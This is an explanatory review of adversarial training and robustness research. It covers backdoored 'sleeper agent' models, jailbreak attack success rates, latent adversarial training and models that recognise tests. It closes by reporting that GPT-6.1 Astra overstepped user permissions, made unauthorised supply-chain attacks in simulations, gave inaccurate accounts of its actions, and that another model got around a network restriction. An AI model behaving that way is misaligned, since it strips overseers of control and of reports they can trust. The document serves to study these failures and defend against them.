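Yin and colleagues tested whether adding low-frequency noise to the training pictures would protect against fog, using noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Frequencies therefore explain part of the conflict, but matching the frequencies of a natural shift is not enough to reproduce it. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of altered pictures, improved results on nearly all the types of damage they tested.

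*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to simulated changes, such as fog added by a computer, predicts robustness to natural ones weakly at best. It also stresses that comparisons should account for ordinary accuracy, since otherwise a classifier that is simply better at the task may look more robust. The only intervention that helped with several natural shifts was training on more diverse data.

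Adversarial training can also increase a model's reliance on spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows how this happens in a linear model. When the model uses more features, an attacker with a limited budget has to spread it over them and can change each one less. A feature that adds no information about the label can therefore still help the model withstand an attack.

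Suppose a model predicts a value from a feature of the bird and a feature of the background, and the two always match in training. The first row of the table is a model that uses only the bird. The second splits its weight equally between the two features. In the third, the background feature has values three times as large, so a third of the weight gives the same signal. The other columns show how far an attacker with budget ε can move the prediction.

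| Weight on bird | Weight on background | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00ε | 1.00ε | 1.00ε |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50ε | 0.71ε | 1.00ε |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50ε | 0.53ε | 0.67ε |

Using the background as well as the bird halves the damage from an ℓ1 attacker, whose budget limits the total change. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget, so the background helps only if its values are large enough that the same change matters less. Adversarial training will produce a model that uses both features wherever this helps. If the background later stops matching the bird, that model makes errors that a model using only the bird would avoid.

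Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds. These classifiers relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, and the effect was larger after training with ℓ2 attacks than with ℓ∞ attacks, as the linear model predicts. Adversarial training may therefore harm the rare groups that group DRO is meant to protect, such as waterbirds on land. The researchers also found that relying on a spurious feature can improve accuracy under attack as long as the feature still matches the label in the test data. This reliance would therefore look like an improvement in a test that uses images from the same source as the training data.

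### Attacks on shifted data

A deployed model may face manipulation and distribution shift at once, as when an attacker alters a picture taken in fog. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust image classifiers under these combined conditions. They used natural variants of the usual test sets and 15 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. They then attacked the shifted pictures with the type of attack each model was trained to resist.

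The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models. BDM ranked first in the benchmark by ordinary robust accuracy, and HAT performed unusually poorly on noise.

| Model | Clean accuracy, usual data | Clean accuracy, shifted data | Robust accuracy, usual data | Robust accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| HAT | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
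| One-step training (Wong and colleagues) | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

Across all models trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points on shifted data. It fell by 30 points in fog and 32 at reduced contrast, which fits Yin and colleagues' explanation. On ImageNet, the average drop was 27 points. Individual models can lose much more than the average. Random Gaussian noise reduced HAT's robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with 9 for a typical model.

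Robust accuracy on the usual data still predicts robust accuracy on shifted data fairly well, and the relationship is nearly linear for many shifts. BDM leads one-step training by 27.4 points on the usual data and 19.1 on shifted data, so about 70% of the improvement carries over. BDM also keeps a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy, 63% compared with 58% for one-step training. Li and colleagues describe the returns as diminishing because the most robust models lose the most points, but that description is a little harsh given how much of the improvement remains.

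Li and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet pictures will not exceed 43% if existing methods continue along the straight line. Extra data, larger models and newer architectures did little to raise a model above the line, although they may move it further along. A few training methods showed some promise of raising models above it.

Language models have had similar trouble outside their training conditions. Gemini 2.5's training against injections protected it much less from TAP with the calendar tool, which the training had left out, than with the email tool. Adversarial training can also make a language model worse at handling harmless changes in its input. The R2D2 model, for example, refused ordinary requests because of their terse style. Neither experiment was designed to measure natural shift, and the comparison with images is only rough because researchers have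 no agreed measure of how much two sets of prompts differ.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A classifier that fails in fog has become less capable, but an agent can fail in a new setting with its capabilities intact by pursuing an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) named this failure goal misgeneralisation and demonstrated it in agents trained on Procgen, a collection of varied, automatically generated games. The variety was meant to help agents cope with new levels, but the failure still occurred in slightly modified games.

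In a typical example, a mouse learns to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse gets the same reward whether it has learned to go to the cheese or to the corner. When somebody moves the cheese, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner runs skilfully through the maze to the empty corner. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, meaning one that leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but to different behaviour elsewhere. The term describes what the agent does and doesn't require a claim about what, if anything, it wants.

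Making the agent more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings. A better model prevents clumsy mistakes, but if the agent judges its plans by the wrong standard, it will also pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The paper also discusses InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions, which competently answered questions its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Goal misgeneralisation might explain this, but that is a conjecture.

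The Procgen experiments suggest that more varied training can help. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), which uses a language model to provide corrective feedback, likewise traces the problem to training that has too little variety or contains a misleading proxy. But a developer who hasn't noticed the proxy doesn't know what kind of variety to add.

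### Minimising the worst regret

Robust optimisation offers a way to search for the missing situations. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents against an adversary that chooses the levels, meaning the particular mazes the agent has to solve. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best reward any agent could get there and the reward this agent gets. In symbols, the objective is

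$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\ell\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell)\Big]$$

where π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), Λ is the adversary's distribution over levels ℓ, and V is the expected reward. This has the form of distributionally robust optimisation, with regret as the loss and every distribution over levels in the uncertainty set.

Choosing levels by low reward instead would not work as well. If walls surround the cheese in some mazes, every policy gets zero reward there, so an adversary looking for low rewards could keep choosing those mazes and the mouse would learn nothing. Regret in those mazes is also zero, so an adversary looking for high regret would ignore them. Maximising the worst payoff and minimising the worst regret can also lead to different choices, as in Sniedovich's table of three options. Option A has the best worst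 payoff, but its largest regret is 5, when its payoff is 4 and B's is 9. Option C's payoff is never more than 4 below the best available, so minimising the worst regret selects C.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems that compare this objective with ordinary training. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is in the corner in 99.9% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average reward. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if any policy within 0.01 of the optimum is acceptable, this one is too. When the cheese is elsewhere, it may earn nothing. The first theorem shows that ordinary training permits this outcome whenever levels with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome is.

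Under minimax regret, the adversary can choose to present only mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and the policy's regret on those mazes may be close to 1. The second theorem shows that if a policy's worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the best possible, its reward is also within 0.01 of the best possible under any distribution of levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, but a slightly weaker version of the theorem covers policies that can't.

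### Experiments in three small worlds

The experiments used three kinds of maze on a 15 by 15 grid. In each, most training levels rewarded the proxy goal as much as the intended one, and the test used only levels that usually distinguished the two goals. The last column gives the approximate share of training levels that had to be of this second type for ordinary training to avoid the failure.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
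|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10% |

Ordinary training here meant domain randomisation, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared it with two methods that look for high-regret levels. One, a version of prioritised level replay (PLR), stores the highest-regret levels found so far and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also randomly changes those levels to produce new ones.

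Both methods usually trained on the revealing levels far more often than chance would predict. In the first world, they avoided the failure when only 1% of the underlying levels were revealing, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. When given the exact best possible reward, ACCEL avoided the failure in all three worlds at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

Outside such small worlds, the trainer usually can't calculate the best possible reward and has to estimate it. The practical version estimated regret as the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level minus its current average. This fails when the agent has never done well on that level. In the third world, most training levels had three keys and ten chests, while the levels that would reveal the problem had ten keys and three chests. An agent that collected too many keys rarely earned a high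 reward on those levels by luck, so the estimated regret stayed low and the adversary passed over them. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training.

An adversary also can't choose a level it can't reach. When the training distribution contained no revealing levels, PLR could not find any. ACCEL could still prevent the failure, but only if its random changes could create revealing levels, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner. The theorem's guarantee covers every shift within the space of levels, but a real developer may not know whether that space includes the situation that will matter.

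Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare failures. That seems plausible where the designer can simulate a wide range of situations and score them correctly. The method relies on a reward that stays correct in the rare cases the adversary seeks out. If the designer had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, because the cheese was always there, the mouse would have zero regret when it went to the corner and ignored the cheese, so the adversary would not detect the failure.

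## Whether adversarial training changes a model's goals or only its tested behaviour

If adversarial training stops an agent from misbehaving under every attack in a test, the agent may now pursue the intended goal. It should then also behave well in situations unlike the test. Or it may have learned to behave well only on inputs that resemble the attacks, and still misbehave elsewhere. Both agents get the same score, so developers can't use the score to distinguish them. Testing in new situations can reveal the difference, but only if developers can build a situation in which the second agent misbehaves.

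### The hope of a model that never fails badly

In several posts, including *Worst-case guarantees* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for training on worst cases. If a powerful system can quickly do irreversible harm, he reasons, good average performance isn't enough, because a single failure may be too many. He distinguishes benign failures, in which a system performs poorly in an unfamiliar situation, from malign ones, in which it remains competent but works towards an unintended goal, and argues that only the malign ones have to be ruled out completely.

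*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post from research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, quotes two conditions he sets for "acceptable" behaviour. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and does well on average, its developers can be happy with it. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour in every case shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting are both acceptable. An email agent could send a clumsy reply and still meet this standard, but it couldn't send the user's passwords to a stranger.

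Developers who use adversarial training hope that if the adversary eventually finds no more inputs that lead to unacceptable behaviour, none are left. Christiano points out that some probably remain. He imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 25th would then take just over a year to find and the 35th more than a thousand years, but a system in wide use could still run into either.

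Developers also cannot directly test the failures that matter most, because it is unsafe to give an AI system a real catastrophically dangerous option to see what it does. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on controlling what AI systems aim for, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". The system has to reject such options whenever it has them, but developers can only observe its behaviour in safer situations and hope that it carries over.

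### Redwood Research's story filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried Christiano's approach on a task where failures were harmless and easy to recognise. In AXRP's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), the project's lead researcher credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into two parts. The first is judging whether an AI system's action was good, which people find hard, and the second is avoiding catastrophes. Redwood studied the second part.

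Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a language model that continues short pieces of fan fiction. A "catastrophe" was any continuation in which a character suffered a new injury. A classifier with 304 million parameters read each continuation and rejected it if an injury seemed too likely. After initial training on 166,210 labelled examples, the classifier went through three rounds of attack:

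1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, which produced 1,492 labelled training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This produced 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. This produced 4,904 examples.

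The researchers retrained the classifier after each round, then measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure:

| Measure | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed among ordinary continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

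The last row shows why random testing is a poor measure of reliability. The classifier was already so accurate on ordinary text that 100,000 test examples revealed no improvement, although attackers now needed twice as long to fool it. The training did no visible harm to ordinary performance. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories because the generator could write another.

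Doubling the search time is far from ruling out failures, since at 44 minutes each, one person could still find about ten in an eight-hour day. The failures did seem milder, with injuries that were implied or had happened earlier in the story, but members of the research team found passages with direct injuries when they attacked the classifier themselves. Most passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so its remaining weaknesses were largely old ones that the training had missed. Redwood later described the tone of its announcement as "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results" in an added note, which is reproduced on the page for BlueDot Impact's *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*.

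These failures came from a small classifier with imperfect reading comprehension. They show how hard it is to find every failure, even in a model whose behaviour doesn't depend on distinguishing attacks from ordinary use.

### Learning to recognise the attack

If a model's failures are random, a long run of clean tests provides some reassurance. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* works this out for a model that has behaved acceptably m times in training and will act n times in use. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is

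$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a model passes a million tests without a failure, the chance that it later fails at least once is about 0.1% if it acts 1,000 times and 50% if it acts a million times. To keep that chance low, the developer needs to run many more tests than the number of times the model will act.

This calculation assumes that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training. The post also considers a model that appears aligned in training but would act differently once deployed. Such a model would look for any sign of whether it is in training or deployment. The date is an obvious one, since training data always comes from the past.

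A better sign for the model would be easy to check but nearly impossible to fake. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A model could behave well until its input contains those primes, which it could check with one multiplication. No adversary could produce that input during training without factoring the number, but somebody may well publish the factors one day.

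*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether safety training removes behaviour that depends on a trigger. The researchers planted backdoors in language models, including one that made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They then tried adversarial training, using prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the planted trigger. The models learned to behave well on those prompts but still behaved harmfully when the trigger appeared. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, note that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor.

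Each prompt the red team finds made the model misbehave without the real trigger. The trainer can lower the loss on all these prompts by making the model misbehave only when the exact trigger is present. If no training example contains the trigger, the loss does not penalise what the model does when the trigger appears.

The researchers planted the backdoor on purpose, so their experiment shows that adversarial training can fail to remove one, but not that ordinary training would ever produce a backdoor. The result applies most directly to attackers who tamper with training data, since they would also plant the trigger deliberately. It is weaker evidence about goals that might arise by accident, which could be easier or harder to remove than a planted backdoor.

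A model can also learn to recognise the training attacks without concealing anything. R2D2, for example, had partly learned to refuse a style of writing. This problem is much more ordinary than deception but has the same effect on test scores.

### Searching for a description of the input

Christiano proposes solving the RSA-2048 problem by making the adversary's job easier. The adversary only has to describe an input on which the model misbehaves, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce one. He calls the description a pseudo-input and the method relaxed adversarial training.

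The post on relaxed adversarial training proposes penalising the model according to the product of two probabilities. If α is the description and x is an input in use, the penalty is based on

$$P(x\text{ fits }\alpha)\times P(\text{the model behaves unacceptably}\mid x\text{ fits }\alpha)$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the factors will appear while the model is in use, and a 90% chance that the model would misbehave if they did. The overall chance of this misbehaviour is 9%, and the trainer can penalise the model for that risk without knowing what the factors are.

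The descriptions need some restriction, because "an input that would make the model do harm" fits every possible failure, and no model could be shown to be safe against it. Multiplying by the first probability helps because it gives far-fetched situations little weight.

The hard part is estimating the second probability without running the model on the input. This requires examining the model's internal workings with tools that a deceptive model couldn't fool. Christiano gives a reason to think this is possible. Training only makes a model competent at things it does during training, so a competent but malign failure must use parts of the network that are already active on ordinary training data. An overseer might find those parts before the trigger appears. His argument is weaker for models whose abilities extend well beyond their training data.

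### Attacking the model's internal states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) puts part of this idea into practice. The attack changes the model's activations partway through the computation, much as continuous adversarial training shifts the embeddings at the start. The trainer doesn't need to know which input would produce those activations.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into an early part f, which turns an input into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into an answer. The objective is then

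$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is the objective used by Mądry and colleagues, with δ added to the activations instead of the input. Nobody expects a real attacker to alter the activations, but Casper and colleagues chose this attack because a network's later layers represent concepts more abstractly than raw pixels or words do. A small change there might cause a failure that would take an enormous search over inputs to find.

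The attack above is untargeted. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version, which tries to bring out a particular kind of bad behaviour. For each training step, they:

1. take a prompt with a good answer and a bad one;
2. run the prompt through the model and use projected gradient descent to find changes to its activations that make the bad answer more likely, usually at four evenly spaced layers, with a limit on the size of the change at each;
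3. keep those changes in place and train the weights to prefer the good answer;
4. alternate this with ordinary training, or penalise drift from the original model on harmless text, to preserve its abilities.

The attack changes activations only on the tokens of the prompt, because the attacker and the trainer are working towards different answers.

The attack used in latent adversarial training (LAT) may produce some activations that no input could cause. This lets LAT cover failures nobody has found, but some of the training may go into resisting situations that can't occur. As with changes to an image's pixels, setting too loose a limit on changes to the activations makes the model overcautious.

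### Results on images and jailbreaks

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, four triggered by a small patch and four by something that occurs naturally in some pictures. They then trained it further on clean pictures, with attacks either on the pixels or on the activations. The second method, latent adversarial training (LAT), gave the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness. On a measure combining the two, its gains were 68% larger than those of pixel-based training, both for patch backdoors and for 18 kinds of attack left out of the training, but only 1.5% larger for backdoors with natural triggers.

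Training on pixel attacks made most of the networks more vulnerable to the 18 other attacks, whereas Kang and colleagues had found that such training usually helped. On Redwood's injury task, latent adversarial training (LAT) did only about 1% better than training on embedding attacks.

The results for jailbreaks are more clearly positive. Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B with the same training plus attacks on the model's embeddings and activations. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

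| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The full method had the lowest attack success rate under each of the four attacks. It lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3% but hardly affected its willingness to answer harmless requests. The table doesn't separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks. The judge counted some harmless responses as successful attacks, so the true success rates may be lower.

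On Llama 2, the method used over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, but about 36 times fewer GPU hours. The researchers could still jailbreak their Llama 3 model manually by asking about the history of a weapon and then how people make it.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested LAT on five language models with planted backdoors, each of which made the model respond harmfully to a secret keyword. The trainers didn't use the keyword. They used preference training (DPO) towards harmless answers, with and without latent attacks that tried to bring out harmful ones. A separate model then scored the responses, with higher scores for safer ones. The results for three of the five were:

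| Keyword | Before training, with keyword | DPO, with keyword | DPO and LAT, with keyword | DPO and LAT, without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone did little to weaken the backdoor in the second model, and it slightly strengthened the backdoor in one of the two models not shown. Adding LAT greatly weakened the backdoors in all five models, but the last two columns show that the keyword still had an effect afterwards, particularly for ILoveAppleJuice.

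The evidence does not fully support the paper's suggestion that LAT solves the problem described in *Sleeper Agents*. The experiments used different backdoors from those in *Sleeper Agents*, and every model had fewer than ten billion parameters. The trainers also knew roughly what the bad behaviour was, so they could collect harmful text as a target for the attack. A developer worried about an unknown goal would have no such target.

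Untargeted latent adversarial training (LAT) doesn't need a specified target behaviour, but it is less reliable. In some of the text-generation experiments by Casper and colleagues, both untargeted LAT and ordinary adversarial training made a model more susceptible to its backdoor. Depending on the settings, LAT can therefore fail in the same way as the ordinary adversarial training it was meant to improve. A developer who doesn't know the backdoor's trigger can't easily check whether this has happened.

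### Behaviour that returns after a little training

Retraining a model gives some evidence about whether safety training removed an ability or only suppressed it. If the ability returns after retraining on a few examples, most of what it depends on was probably still in the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget potentially dangerous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, then retrained them on two examples of the forgotten material for up to 20 steps. Scores on tests of that knowledge rose by an average of 15.7 percentage points. Retraining recovered 74.7% of the difference from the original model in models trained without latent adversarial training (LAT), compared with 59.9% in models trained with it. LAT made the forgetting more durable, but the models still regained more than half of the lost performance.

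Having dangerous knowledge is not the same as having a goal, because a model could keep the knowledge without ever being inclined to use it. But the experiment does show that a model can score low after training and still have the ability almost intact. Researchers have compared fine-tuning to putting a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the circuitry responsible for bad behaviour, and say their results support but don't yet confirm that it does.

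### Models that recognise a test

A model that can work out that it is being tested can behave differently under test, even without a planted trigger. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published results on training models not to scheme (covertly pursue unintended goals). The training taught the models to reason about a set of written rules before acting. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% on a broad range of tests unlike those in training.

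The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this possibility, and more common when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests. The training probably did change the models' behaviour more generally, but the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% doesn't reliably measure how much.

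It is difficult to keep a model from recognising tests just by making the tests harder. A more elaborate attack can be easier to recognise as a test, because ordinary users rarely write anything like it. Tests that closely imitate ordinary work should help, but they take more effort to build and grade.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and failures without an attacker

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. News reports call these accounts "deceptive", which describes the model's behaviour but doesn't establish why it behaved that way.

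This happened without anyone manipulating the model. An agent trained against injections learns to ignore instructions from people who have no authority over it, but here the user's request was legitimate and the model exceeded its permission while carrying it out. The resignation letter would have been just as unwelcome if the agent had come up with it on its own as a way to deal with a full inbox.

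The problem seems to have arisen partly because GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards a finished task can favour an agent that works around a restriction over one that stops to ask.

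Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra show the same kind of failure in more detail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it did so despite an explicit instruction that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then justified the action as harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

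In those runs, the model could identify the limit, so teaching it to recognise limits better wouldn't have been enough. The training would have to change what it does after recognising one. AISI also warned that the model may have realised it was in a simulation, which could have affected its behaviour. A model that believes the targets aren't real might take risks it would otherwise avoid, so the 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often it would attack real systems.

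At least one such failure has happened outside a simulation. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to find the cause of the model's problems, keep the same base model for future versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The company could also search for legitimate tasks that lead the model to overstep, and train on those as it does on injections. Both approaches require someone to decide what the user has permitted in each task and to check the model's actions directly. If the grader relies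 on the model's own account of its work, training can reward an inaccurate account as readily as good behaviour.
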